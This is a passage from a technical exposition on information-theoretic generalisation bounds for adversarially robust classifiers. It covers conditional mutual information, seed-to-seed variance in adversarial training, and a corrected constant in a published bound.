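The risk on new data is different. Since it is never negative, Markov's inequality applies:

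$$\Pr\big[R_\varepsilon(W)\ge a\big]\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb E\,R_\varepsilon(W)}{a}.$$

By Markov's inequality, being 95% sure that a run's adversarial error rate will be below 0.5 requires a bound of 0.025 on the average. For 99% certainty, the bound must be 0.005. The inequality uses only the mean, but rare but very large values can bring the true probability close to its limit. In the example with mean sensitivity 1.99, it limits the probability of a sensitivity of 100 to 1.99%, and the true probability is 1%.

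Because the generalisation gap can be negative, Markov's inequality does not apply to it directly, so Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020) also bound the mean squared gap in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*. For losses between 0 and 1, it is at most $(3\,\mathrm{CMI}+2)/n$, where the conditional mutual information (CMI) is measured in nats, units of about 1.44 bits. This covers any loss in that range, including the 0-1 loss under attack. With 10,000 examples and a CMI of 100 nats, the mean squared gap is at most 0.0302. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a gap of 0.5 or more is then at most about 12%, and the probability of a gap of 0.25 or more is at most about 48%. Steinke and Zakynthinou point out that this probability bound falls only polynomially as the gap grows, whereas a "high probability" bound would fall exponentially.

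Some theorems cover a single training run. *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density* (2020) derives bounds that hold with high probability over the draw of the training sample and a single set of weights learned from it. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) notes that practitioners usually want this kind of guarantee, but that it is the hardest to obtain, while bounds on the average are the easiest.

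Repeated training can also strengthen a guarantee on the average. If one run has at most a one-in-five chance of reaching an adversarial error rate of 0.5, the chance that five runs on independent samples all reach it is at most 1 in 3,125. Identifying a good run then requires a reliable measurement of robustness on held-out data.

### How much robustness varies between runs

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same image network on CIFAR-10 with more than twenty methods. They ran each method three times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines an algorithm's random choices. The table shows three of the methods' accuracy under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

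| Training method | Mean accuracy under attack | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 44.33% | 0.08 points |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09% | 5.33 points |
| ELLE | 32.46% | 25.27 points |

PGD-AT trains against an attack that takes many small steps. FGSM-RS and ELLE save time with a single-step attack, which risks catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to stronger attacks partway through training. The figures for ELLE would fit two runs at about 47% and one at about 3%.

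*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reports each run of another single-step method separately. Two of four seeds reached about 50.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the other two collapsed to 7.57% and 7.48%. The mean, 29.1%, is more than 21 points away from every run. Clean accuracy did not reveal the collapse, since it was about 92% in the collapsed runs and 80% in the others. A version that resets the weights when robustness drops had no collapse in four runs, but the paper acknowledges that four runs are too few to rule out a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

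Randomness in the attack cannot explain such differences. *RobustBench* (2020) ran AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four fixed models and found that accuracy varied very little.

Certified robustness can vary widely too, even among networks with almost the same clean accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST's handwritten digits, changing only the seed. Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At an L∞ budget of 0.007, a verifier certified an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For networks detecting frost in images of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation of the certified percentage was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the budget.

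Some of this spread may come from differences in how easy the networks are to verify, because Le and Cao counted only images that the verifier could certify within five minutes. They also used an ordinary training loss, so networks trained for certification may vary less. The training sample stayed essentially the same in each of these experiments, whereas the theorem's average also covers variation between samples.

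Picking the best seed afterwards helps only if its advantage carries over to new data. Le and Cao split their test images in half and compared how many images each network had certified in each half. The correlation between the halves was at least 0.97 on MNIST but as low as 0.31 on the Mars images. Held-out data can also mislead when the attack is too weak or the held-out images are unrepresentative. One of the collapsed CIFAR-10 networks correctly classified 59% of its validation images under a ten-step attack, but only 7.57% of the test images under AutoAttack.

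## Carrying the bound from training data to new data

The perturbation term limits adversarial risk on the training sample. Extending the bound to new data requires a limit on the adversarial generalisation gap, which Yang and colleagues adapt from a theorem by Steinke and Zakynthinou on conditional mutual information.

### Candidate pairs and hidden bits

Imagine drawing $2n$ examples instead of $n$ and arranging them in $n$ pairs. For each pair, a fair coin decides which of the two candidates goes into the training sample. The other one is a "ghost" example, which the algorithm never receives. Let $\tilde Z$ be the full set of pairs (the supersample), let $U_1,\dots,U_n$ be the selection bits, each 0 or 1, and let $W$ be the weights that the algorithm learns from the selected examples. The conditional mutual information is

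$$\mathrm{CMI}=I(W;U\mid\tilde Z),$$

the average amount that $W$ tells someone about the selection bits if they already know all the pairs. The ghosts exist only in the analysis, so nobody has to collect them.

Before anyone looks at the weights, the $n$ coin flips carry $n$ bits of uncertainty, or $n\ln2\approx0.69n$ nats. The weights can remove at most all of it, so CMI is never more than $n\ln2$. It is zero for an algorithm that ignores its data and reaches the maximum for one that stores every training example. (If two candidates in a pair are identical, no output can reveal which one the coin selected, so storage falls short of the maximum when examples repeat.)

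For example, an algorithm might receive two numbers, one picked by a fair coin from each of two pairs, and output the larger. If the pairs are (1, 4) and (2, 3), the four equally likely selections give outputs of 2, 3, 4 and 4. An output of 2 or 3 reveals both coin flips, while an output of 4 reveals only the first, so the output reveals 1.5 bits on average. If the pairs were (1, 2) and (3, 4), it would always reveal one bit. When the numbers are drawn from a continuous distribution, the output reveals one bit for a third of the possible pairings and an average of 1.5 bits for the rest, so the CMI is 4/3 bits, or 0.92 nats, out of a possible 1.39.

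The ordinary mutual information between the sample and the output is infinite for this algorithm, because the output reproduces one training number to infinitely many decimal places. Steinke and Zakynthinou describe their conditioning as normalising the information in each data point to one bit. CMI counts only what the weights reveal about which of the $2n$ candidates were selected for training, not what they reveal about the candidates themselves. It therefore never exceeds the ordinary mutual information, and Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information*, show that bounds based on it are tighter. *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* (2021) adds that, when no single example has positive probability, CMI equals the information that the weights carry about the training sample, given the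 pairs.

### Why a large gap gives the training examples away

For the 0-1 loss, a guessing game explains the link between CMI and generalisation. Someone who knows the weights and the pairs tries to guess each selection bit. They pick the candidate with the lower loss as the training example, and flip a coin if the losses are equal. If the expected generalisation gap is $g$, this guess is right with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac g2$, averaged over the pairs. With a gap of 0.4, they would correctly identify 70% of the training examples on average.

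Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits the accuracy of guesses by the information behind them, now caps the gap. For $n=10{,}000$ and a CMI of 100 nats, each pair has 0.01 nats on average, and no method of guessing can be right more than about 57% of the time. The gap is therefore at most about 0.14. The general formula for losses between 0 and 1, which Steinke and Zakynthinou prove by a different route, is

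$$\big|\mathbb E[R(W)-\hat R(W)]\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{CMI}}{n}}.$$

At the maximum CMI, the formula gives 1.18, which is vacuous. It becomes informative below $n/2$ nats, about 72% of the maximum.

The formula bounds the average gap across runs, so negative gaps in some runs could offset large positive gaps in others. This matters little, because Steinke and Zakynthinou also bound the average absolute gap by the same expression with $\mathrm{CMI}+\ln2$ in place of CMI. In the example, the bound rises only from 0.1414 to 0.1419.

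### One quantity for every loss

CMI is defined in terms of the learning algorithm and the data distribution, without a loss function. For a given budget, the worst-case loss $\ell_\varepsilon(w,z)$ is another function of the weights and an example. The theorem therefore applies to it unchanged, and for a fixed training algorithm the CMI is the same for every budget and attack norm. An algorithm that trains on attacked inputs is a different algorithm from one that trains on clean inputs, so it has its own CMI.

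The same number bounds the gap for every loss, so a large gap for one loss limits what the bound can guarantee for the others. If an algorithm's average adversarial gap is 0.49, as large as the gap of the image network that Yin and colleagues cite, then $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{CMI}/n}$ must be at least 0.49. The formula then cannot guarantee a clean gap smaller than 0.49, however well the algorithm does on clean data.

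Steinke and Zakynthinou also define an evaluated CMI, which measures only the information that the losses on the $2n$ candidates give about the selection. It is never larger than CMI, because the losses can be computed from the weights and the pairs. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples* (2023) further reduces the two losses in each pair to a single number, such as their difference.

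These smaller quantities do depend on the loss, so a value computed for clean loss can't be used for loss under attack. Suppose a network classifies all $2n$ clean candidates correctly, but withstands attacks only around its training examples. The clean 0-1 losses are all 0 and carry no information about the bits, so the evaluated CMI is 0. The 0-1 losses under attack are 0 for every training example and 1 for every ghost, so every bit can be recovered from them.

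### The theorem and its proof

The hinge loss has no upper limit, so a bound on its gap needs some measure of how large the loss can get. The 2021 theorem (equation 3 in the paper) reads

$$\mathbb E\,R_\varepsilon(W)\;\le\;\mathbb E\,\hat R_\varepsilon(W)+\sqrt{\frac2n\;\mathrm{CMI}\;\;\mathbb E_Z\Big[\sup_{w\in\mathcal W_A}\big(\ell(w,Z)+\varepsilon\,C_{w,Z}\big)^2\Big]}.$$

For each new example $Z$, the supremum is the largest value, over the reachable weights, of clean loss plus budget times joint sensitivity constant. The loss scale is the root mean square of these values. Yang and colleagues prove the inequality by using adversarial loss in Steinke and Zakynthinou's proof.

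Start with symmetrisation. For any weights $w$, let $d_i(w)=\ell_\varepsilon(w,Z_{i,1})-\ell_\varepsilon(w,Z_{i,0})$ be the difference between the adversarial losses on the two candidates in pair $i$. If $U_i=0$, the algorithm trained on $Z_{i,0}$, and $d_i(W)$ is the ghost's loss minus the training example's loss. If $U_i=1$, the sign is reversed. The average loss on the ghosts minus the average loss on the training sample is therefore

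$$g(W,U)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(1-2U_i)\,d_i(W).$$

The ghost samples are new data to $W$, so the mean of $g(W,U)$ is exactly the expected adversarial gap. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) notes that people compute similar quantities when they assess an algorithm in practice, using a test set as the ghost samples.

Now keep the pairs and the weights, but flip all the coins again to get new bits $U'$ that have nothing to do with $W$. Each difference then gets a random sign, and the mean of $g(W,U')$ is zero. The whole gap thus comes from the dependence between the weights and the true bits, which CMI measures. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality (the change of measure) makes this precise. For any $t>0$,

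$$t\;\mathbb E\,g(W,U)\;\le\;\mathrm{CMI}+\mathbb E_{\tilde Z}\ln\mathbb E_{W,U'}\,e^{\,t\,g(W,U')}.$$

Hoeffding's lemma deals with the exponential. For fixed weights, pair $i$ contributes $+d_i/n$ or $-d_i/n$ with equal probability, and the average of $e^{td_i/n}$ and $e^{-td_i/n}$ is at most $e^{t^2d_i^2/2n^2}$. The new coin flips are independent, so these limits multiply, giving

$$\mathbb E_{U'}\,e^{\,t\,g(w,U')}\;\le\;\exp\Big(\frac{t^2}{2n}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n d_i(w)^2\Big).$$

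The average over $W$ is still inside the logarithm, so the proof replaces the exponent by its supremum over all reachable weights. The mean over runs was enough for the training data, but it would not give a valid bound here because the largest exponents dominate the logarithm of an average exponential. Suppose the exponent is 0.01 in 99% of runs and 100 in the other 1%, as sensitivities of 1 and 100 could produce after squaring. The average exponent is 1.01, but the logarithm of the average exponential is about 95.

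Write $V$ for the expected value of $\sup_w\frac1n\sum_i d_i(w)^2$. Dividing by $t$ leaves

$$\mathbb E\,g(W,U)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{CMI}}{t}+\frac{t\,V}{2n}.$$

Increasing $t$ reduces the first part but increases the second. Their sum is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2n\,\mathrm{CMI}/V}$, where the two parts are equal and add up to $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{CMI}\,V/n}$. With a CMI of 100 nats, 10,000 examples and $V=1$, the best $t$ is 1,414 and each part is 0.071.

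The proof is sound for adversarial loss up to this point. It also uses the same weights for all the pairs, so it takes the supremum of the mean, which is tighter than the mean of suprema in the theorem.

### Checking the constant

$V$ contains squared differences between the losses on two examples, while the theorem contains the squared loss on one example. Converting the first into the second determines the constant in front of CMI. Let $M(z)$ be the largest absolute value of the loss on $z$ over all reachable weights.

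If losses may be negative, two of them can differ by as much as $M(z_1)+M(z_2)$. The square of this sum is at most $2M(z_1)^2+2M(z_2)^2$, which has mean $4\,\mathbb E M^2$, so the factor 2 in the proof becomes 8. This matches the $8/n$ in Steinke and Zakynthinou's theorem for arbitrary real losses. Non-negative losses, such as the hinge loss, differ by at most the larger of $M(z_1)$ and $M(z_2)$. The squared difference is then at most $M(z_1)^2+M(z_2)^2$, which has mean $2\,\mathbb E M^2$, and the constant falls to $4/n$.

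Yang and colleagues give $2/n$, which their proof obtains by wrongly bounding the average squared difference by $\mathbb E M^2$. Consider an algorithm that always outputs the same predictor, whose loss is $L$ with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Two independent examples have different losses with probability $2\times0.1\times0.9=0.18$, so the average squared difference is $0.18L^2$. This exceeds the average squared loss, $0.1L^2$, which is the upper bound used in the proof. The step also fails for the 0-1 loss of any fixed classifier with an error rate strictly between 0 and one half.

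The example refutes the derivation but not the theorem. A fixed predictor has a CMI of zero and an expected gap of zero, so the inequality holds for it with any constant.

The printed inequality is true, and the proof needs only a small change to the loss, which is to subtract $M(z)/2$ from the adversarial loss on every example $z$. Since $M(z)$ does not depend on the learned weights, it has the same average on training data and new data, so subtracting it does not change the expected gap. The shifted loss lies between $-M(z)/2$ and $M(z)/2$, so its square is at most $M(z)^2/4$. Steinke and Zakynthinou's theorem for real losses then applies with $8/n$, and the factor of $1/4$ reduces this to $2/n$. Bounding $M(Z)$ by the largest value of $\ell(w,Z)+\varepsilon C_{w,Z}$ gives equation 3 as printed.

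Subtracting the midpoint between the largest and smallest reachable loss does even better:

$$\big|\mathbb E[R_\varepsilon(W)-\hat R_\varepsilon(W)]\big|\le\sqrt{\frac2n\;\mathrm{CMI}\;\;\mathbb E_Z\Big[\big(\sup_w\ell_\varepsilon(w,Z)-\inf_w\ell_\varepsilon(w,Z)\big)^2\Big]}.$$

The loss scale is now the range of losses that training can produce on a single example. A hard example adds nothing to this scale if every classifier that training can produce has the same loss on it.

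The constant cannot be lowered much further. Suppose the true label is always $+1$, inputs are continuous, and a learner predicts $+1$ on its training inputs and $-1$ everywhere else. Its training error is 0, its error on new data is 1, and its CMI is $n\ln2$. For the bound to reach 1, the constant must be at least $1/\ln2\approx1.44$.

### The complete bound in numbers

Combining equation 3 with the bound on adversarial training risk gives a guarantee in terms of the clean training loss. For example, if the clean training risk is 0.2, the joint sensitivity constant is 5 for every example and all reachable weights, and the budget is 0.1, then the perturbation term is $5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$ and adversarial training risk is at most 0.7. If the largest clean loss is 1 on every example, the loss scale is $1+0.5=1.5$. The table gives the total for the three constants with 10,000 training examples,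 first with a CMI of 100 nats and then with the maximum of 6,931.

| Constant | Justification | Gap term at 100 nats | Total at 100 nats | Total at the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Any real loss | 0.42 | 1.12 | 4.23 |
| 4 | Non-negative loss, direct conversion | 0.30 | 1.00 | 3.20 |
| 2 | Non-negative loss, after the shift | 0.21 | 0.91 | 2.47 |

The total bounds the expected adversarial hinge loss, and therefore the probability that an attack leaves at least one label wrong. A total of 1 or more is vacuous as a bound on that probability. At 100 nats, whether the bound is vacuous depends on the choice of constant, but at the maximum CMI it is vacuous for every constant in the table.

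More data shrinks only the gap term, and only if CMI grows more slowly than the number of examples $n$. With CMI fixed at 100 nats, 40,000 examples would halve the gap term to 0.11, but the total would still be 0.81.

The loss scale of 1.5 is optimistic. For the single-label support vector machine with penalty $\lambda=0.01$, the weights were only guaranteed to have norm at most 14.1. If inputs have length at most 1, the clean hinge loss could be as high as 15.1, and an L2 attack with a budget of 0.1 could add another 1.4. Using this limit of 16.6 as the theorem's loss scale gives a gap term of 2.3, even with the constant 2 and only 100 nats. The true supremum may be much smaller, but using a smaller value in the theorem would require a proof.

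Using two losses gives a tighter bound on the error rate. The first is the 0-1 loss under attack, which counts a prediction as wrong if any label is wrong. This loss never exceeds 1, so the CMI theorem gives a gap term of $\sqrt{2\times100/10{,}000}=0.14$ regardless of the weights. The second is the adversarial hinge loss, which is at most 0.7 on the training sample and bounds the adversarial error rate there. Adding the two terms gives 0.84 instead of 0.91. For the support vector machine, the same change cuts the gap term from 2.3 to 0.14. The change is valid because the training algorithm stays the same, and its CMI applies to every loss used to evaluate the learned weights.

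### The budget enters twice

In equation 3, a larger budget raises the perturbation term and also the loss scale inside the square root. With the numbers above, the total is

$$0.2+5\varepsilon+0.141\,(1+5\varepsilon).$$

Without an attack, the bound is 0.34. A budget of 0.1 adds 0.5 through the perturbation term and 0.07 through the gap term. At the maximum CMI, the factor 0.141 becomes 1.18, and the same budget adds more through the gap term (0.59) than through the perturbation term. The two increases are equal when CMI is $n/2$ nats.

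For a linear classifier with one label, the second cost is avoidable. The attack lowers every margin by the same reach $r$, so two examples with margins $m_1$ and $m_2$ have adversarial losses that differ by at most $|m_1-m_2|$, whatever the budget. Steinke and Zakynthinou use this limit for clean hinge loss. If no reachable weights have L2 norm above $c$, and $v$ is the total variance of the coordinates of $yx$ (the input multiplied by its label), their theorem gives a gap of at most

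$$2c\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{CMI}\;v}{n}}.$$

The same expression holds under an L2 attack because $r$ cancels. For $c=5$, $v=0.04$, 100 nats and 10,000 examples, it equals 0.2 at every attack budget. Under equation 3, by contrast, raising the budget from 0.1 to 0.5 would add 0.28 to the gap term if all weights up to norm 5 were reachable and all inputs had the same length.

The cancellation is more complicated when each example has several labels. Two examples with the same labels have the same signed weight vectors, so a given subset of labels is equally sensitive in both, and the budget still drops out of the limit on the difference between their losses. If the examples have different labels, the budget can remain. For instance, with two aligned unit weight vectors, an L2 attack with a budget of 0.1 can add 0.2 to the loss of an example whose two labels agree, but at most 0.1 if they disagree.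 Equation 3 includes the full budget in both cases because it depends on the size of the losses rather than their differences.

### Using the weights that training produced

The supremum can still be infinite, for instance when an algorithm adds Gaussian noise to its weights. Steinke and Zakynthinou point out that some limit on the weights is necessary, because scaling them up also scales up the loss. To use the norm of the actual weights instead of the largest possible norm, they divide the hinge loss by $\|w\|$. The differences between examples then no longer depend on the size of the weights, and the theorem bounds the gap as a multiple of $\|W\|$.

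For a single-label linear classifier, this also works under attack, because the budget cancels as before. With $v=0.04$ and 10,000 examples, the probability that the gap is at least $0.2\,\|W\|$ is at most 6%. The result assumes that CMI is at most 100 nats for every possible supersample, which is stricter than assuming an average of 100 nats over random supersamples. The guarantee is also weak for large weights, since $0.2\,\|W\|$ is a gap of 1 when the norm is 5.

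Wang and Mao (2024), in *Generalization Bounds via Conditional f-Information*, avoid the supremum by a different proof. They assume that the losses on two examples never differ by more than 1, as is true of the 0-1 loss under attack. Let $I$ be the information that a pair's loss difference carries about its selection bit, and let $q$ be the mean squared loss difference for the weights that the algorithm actually learns. If all pairs are alike, their bound says that the expected gap $g$ satisfies

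$$g^2\le2\,(q+|g|)\,I.$$

Wang and Mao call this an "oracle" bound because the unknown gap appears on both sides, but solving for it gives $|g|\le I+\sqrt{I^2+2qI}$. The $I$ values over all pairs sum to at most the CMI, so if the CMI is 100 nats and there are 10,000 pairs, $I$ averages at most 0.01 nats per pair. If the learned classifier's adversarial 0-1 losses differ in 10% of pairs, then $q=0.1$ and the gap is at most 0.056, compared with a bound of 0.14 from CMI alone. Wang and Mao argue that square-root bounds are loose because they leave out a factor that may shrink as the sample grows.

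The improvement is largest when the training error under attack is close to zero. For losses between 0 and 1, Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that

$$\mathbb E\,R(W)\le2\,\mathbb E\,\hat R(W)+\frac{3\,\mathrm{CMI}}{n},$$

which applies to adversarial 0-1 loss as well. With 100 nats and 10,000 examples, the last term is 0.03. If the adversarial training error is 0.02, the bound on new data is 0.07, compared with 0.16 from the square-root formula. Doubling the training error makes the new formula worse once that error exceeds about 0.11.

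If the adversarial training error is exactly zero, Wang and Mao's bound is the sum of the $I$ values divided by $n\ln2$, which is at most 0.014 with 100 nats. For the 0-1 loss, the bound holds with equality. But zero error requires every training example, in every run, to be classified correctly and to lie more than the full perturbation budget away from the decision boundary. An upper bound on the hinge loss can establish this only if it is below $1/n$, because a single wrong prediction adds at least 1 to the sum of the losses. The linear perturbation term in the worked example is 0.5, which is far too large, so obtaining the faster rate would require computing the worst-case training loss more exactly.

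## How large the conditional mutual information is

The worked bounds so far assumed a CMI of 100 nats for 10,000 training examples, which is very little. Haghifam and colleagues give a version of Fano's inequality which implies that, at this CMI, someone who knows the weights and all the candidate pairs could name the complete training sample at most 1.5% of the time. An algorithm that stores its whole sample in 1.4% of runs and ignores the data in the rest would have a CMI of about 100 nats.

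For every algorithm, CMI is at most $n\ln2$, here 6,931 nats. It is also at most the entropy of the output, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. A linear classifier with four weights of 32 bits each has at most $2^{128}$ possible outputs, so its CMI is at most 89 nats. With 3,072 such weights, the entropy bound is about 68,139 nats, almost ten times $n\ln2$, so a tighter bound has to come from the way the algorithm uses its data.

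### Algorithms with provably small CMI

Steinke and Zakynthinou prove limits on the conditional mutual information for several kinds of algorithm. The table applies these limits to 10,000 examples. The last column gives the resulting limit on the gap for any loss between 0 and 1, including the 0-1 loss under attack.

| Property of the algorithm | Limit on CMI | Example | CMI (nats) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
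| Output depends on only $k$ examples | $k\ln(2n)$ | $k=10$ | 99 | 0.14 |
| | | $k=100$ | 990 | 0.45 |
| Suitable error minimiser, VC dimension $D$ | $D\ln n+2$ | $D=10$ | 94 | 0.14 |
| | | $D=100$ | 923 | 0.43 |
| Differentially private at level $\alpha$ | $\alpha^2n/2$ | $\alpha=0.1$ | 50 | 0.10 |
| | | $\alpha=0.5$ | 1,250 | 0.50 |
| Total-variation stable at level $\delta$ | $\delta n$ | $\delta=0.01$ | 100 | 0.14 |

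The first bound applies to compression schemes, which select $k$ training examples and compute the weights from those alone. Given the $2n$ candidates, there are at most $(2n)^k$ possible selections, so CMI is at most $k \log(2n)$.

Support vector machines are compression schemes, because their weights depend only on the support vectors, which have margins of at most 1. With 10,000 examples, $k\ln(2n)$ reaches the vacuous level of $n/2$ nats at 505 support vectors. Counting the possible selections without regard to order raises this threshold to about 14% of the sample. The compression limit and the linear perturbation term cannot both be tight for a support vector machine, because the linear term is tight only when most margins are at most 1. If only 14% of them are, the term is about seven times too large at small budgets.

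The VC dimension of a class of binary classifiers is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers without an offset, it equals the number of input coordinates. Steinke and Zakynthinou show that every class has an algorithm that minimises the training error and satisfies the limit in the table. The algorithm must return the same classifier when it is rerun on the training inputs relabelled with that classifier's predictions, even if more inputs labelled the same way are added. Each possible output then corresponds to one labelling of the $2n$ candidates, and a class of VC dimension $D$ allows at most $e^2n^D$ labellings.

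The limit applies to the gap under attack but not to the adversarial training error, which this algorithm does not try to reduce. An algorithm that minimises the error under attack need not be consistent, because added inputs close to the boundary would count as new errors and could change its choice. Support vector machines fail the consistency requirement for a similar reason.

When several labels are trained separately, their limits are summed. For sixteen labels and ten input coordinates, the total is 1,506 nats, which allows a gap of up to 0.55. If all 966 phone apps in Yang and colleagues' dataset were training examples, the sixteen-label limit would be vacuous for five or more input coordinates.

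CMI can be much smaller in special cases. One example is an algorithm that classifies single numbers as "positive" above a threshold, which it places at the smallest positive training example. With probability one half, that example is the smallest positive candidate, with probability about a quarter it is the next one, and so on. The output therefore has less than two bits of entropy for any $n$. CMI even falls towards zero in the problem of learning which coordinates of a random bit string determine its label by their parity, because with enough data only one answer fits. With 20 coordinates and 40 examples, it is below 0.00003 nats.

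An algorithm is differentially private at level $\alpha$ if replacing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\alpha$. The bound on the gap is then $\alpha$, regardless of sample size. For discrete data, *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* derives other bounds that vanish as the sample grows with the privacy level fixed. Total-variation stability is a looser requirement that lets probabilities change by at most $\delta$ in absolute terms.

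### Equation 5 of the 2021 theorem

Yang and colleagues add a limit of their own:

$$\mathrm{CMI}\le \mathrm{ent}(w_1,\dots,w_m)+\mathrm{ent}(\mathcal D_1,\dots,\mathcal D_m).$$

The first term is the entropy of the labels' weight vectors, and the second is the entropy of the data. The inequality holds for discrete weights, but the first term alone is a valid bound, so adding the second only loosens it.

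The second term in the proof is the entropy of the whole supersample, which contains $2n$ independent examples, but it is written as the entropy of the data distribution. The term therefore equals $2n$ times the entropy of one example, which exceeds the cap of $n$ bits whenever an example has more than half a bit of entropy. If each example consisted of ten fair coin flips, 10,000 training examples would give a second term of 200,000 bits, twenty times the largest possible CMI.

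For continuous weights or data, ordinary entropy is infinite. Differential entropy, the usual substitute, depends on the units. Dividing ten weights by 1,000 lowers their differential entropy by 69 nats without changing CMI. Enough further rescaling makes the right-hand side negative, so it cannot be an upper limit on CMI, which is never negative. Yang and colleagues also use equation 5 to argue that aligned weight vectors help clean accuracy, but a smaller upper limit does not imply a smaller CMI.

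### Accuracy can require information

*An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (Yueksel, 2026) summarises several results showing that for some problems no accurate algorithm has a small CMI. In these results, an accurate algorithm is one with low excess risk, which is the population risk minus the lowest population risk that any allowed weights achieve.

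In 2023, Livni proved that, for a problem with quadratic loss, every algorithm with small expected excess risk must output weights that have high mutual information with the training sample. The result left open whether the same is true of CMI. In the same year, Haghifam and colleagues gave an example in which gradient descent generalises well but bounds based on evaluated CMI do not shrink to zero.

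In 2024, Attias and colleagues proved that for algorithms that reach excess risk $\eta$ with high probability, CMI must be at least of order $1/\eta^2$ in one family of convex problems and $1/\eta$ in another. The smallest samples that allow such accuracy are of the same orders, so at those sample sizes CMI is a constant share of its maximum. In 2025, Voitovych and colleagues showed that for every sufficiently accurate algorithm in their setting, a test given the weights and the population mean can recognise a constant share of the training examples while rarely flagging new ones.

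These are worst cases over families of distributions. An algorithm that always outputs the best weights for one particular distribution has zero excess risk on that distribution and zero CMI. The problems also have many dimensions, at least on the order of $n^2\log n$ in Attias and colleagues' theorem. In low dimensions, rounding the weights can keep CMI small while adding little risk. For ten weights in a ball of radius 1 and a loss with slopes of typical size, rounding to a grid fine enough to add only 0.01 to the excess risk limits CMI to about 86 bits, or 60 nats.

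### Small loss differences that reveal the training example

Bounds based on less than the full weights can have the same problem. Yueksel proves that accuracy sometimes requires even loss-difference information, which uses only the difference between the two losses in each pair, to be of order $n$ bits.

The theorem covers linear predictors with weights of length at most 1, a smooth convex loss such as the logistic loss, and inputs whose coordinates are all $\pm1/\sqrt d$, where the dimension $d$ is at least proportional to $n$. If an algorithm reaches excess risk $\eta$ on every distribution in the family, using a sample of the smallest possible order, then on at least one of those distributions its loss differences carry a constant fraction of a bit per pair. The proof assistant Lean has checked the main results.

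Yet every algorithm in this setting has a gap of at most $4L/\sqrt n$, where $L$ limits the slope of the loss. The simplest case shows how the information can be large while the gap is small. Let the loss be $-w\cdot z+\tfrac12\|w\|^2$, so the best weights for a sample are its mean. Each training example makes up $1/n$ of that mean, which lowers its own loss by about $1/n$. In high dimension, other influences on the difference between the two candidates' losses are smaller than this, so the sign of the difference usually shows which candidate was in the sample. The information is therefore close to a full bit, even though the difference is only about 0.001 for a sample of 1,000.

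Yueksel estimated that the loss differences carried 0.89 to 0.92 bits per pair in every run, using samples of 50 to 3,000 examples with $d=64n$. For the loss above, the standard loss-difference bound stayed at about 2.1 while the true gap shrank roughly as $1/n$, so the bound was 128 times the true gap for the smallest sample and 6,290 times for the largest.

The bound fails because it multiplies the information by the range of the losses, and typical loss differences are far smaller than that range. Scaling by the mean square of the differences instead gives a bound of the right order of magnitude. The root mean square of the differences bounds the gap without any information term, and in these experiments it was only 12 to 13% too large. Including the information improves this bound only below half a nat (0.72 bits) per pair, and at 0.9 bits per pair it makes the bound slightly worse.

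The theorem concerns clean losses, but for the linear loss above it also holds under attack, because an attack adds the same amount to every example's loss. Yueksel also shows that an algorithm that is accurate on these distributions cannot be differentially private at a level near zero, so the privacy limit cannot produce a small gap there either.

### A better loss scale for the adversarial bound

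Equation 3 has a worse version of the same weakness, because its loss scale is at least as large as the typical difference between two losses and often far larger.

Yueksel's inequality for a single pair replaces this scale. It requires only a fair selection bit and a loss difference with a finite mean square, so it applies to the hinge loss under attack. Let $d_i(W)$ again be the difference between the adversarial losses on the two candidates in pair $i$. Then

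$$\big|\mathbb E[R_\varepsilon(W)-\hat R_\varepsilon(W)]\big|\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{2\,\mathbb E[d_i(W)^2]\;I(d_i(W);U_i)}\le\sqrt{\frac2n\,\mathrm{CMI}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E[d_i(W)^2]}.$$

The last expression has the form of equation 3, but with an average over learned weights in place of the supremum. Treating the pairs one at a time avoids the step that required the supremum in the original proof, so neither half of the 2021 theorem needs one.

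For the support vector machine with penalty 0.01, the guaranteed loss scale was 16.6 and the gap term was 2.3 at 100 nats. If the adversarial losses in a pair have a root-mean-square difference of 0.8, using that as the scale reduces the gap term to 0.11. The new scale is also less sensitive to rare bad runs. If the typical difference is 1 in 99% of runs and 100 in the rest, the new scale is about 10 instead of 100. With Gaussian noise on the weights, the new scale is finite as long as the inputs have a finite mean square.

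The new scale also grows more slowly with the budget. Suppose the whole population is the three examples with margins 0.4, 1.2 and 3.0, and the weights are fixed at $(3,4)$.

| L2 budget | Scale in equation 3 | Root mean square loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 5.21 | 1.54 |

The value 1.54 is the root mean square difference between the margins themselves, and no budget can push the last column above it.

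Wang and Mao had already noted that loss-difference information alone cannot accurately characterise the gap, and their oracle bound also includes the mean squared difference. Yueksel's inequality is tighter, and it lowers the limit from 0.056 to 0.045 in the earlier example with 0.01 nats per pair and adversarial 0-1 losses that differ in 10% of pairs.

Estimating the mean squared difference requires adversarial losses on examples outside the training sample, but averaging those losses already estimates the adversarial risk directly. The supremum is far looser, though an algorithm's design sometimes limits it in advance. The new scale is therefore more useful for explaining why a gap is small than for certifying that it is.

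### Other information measures

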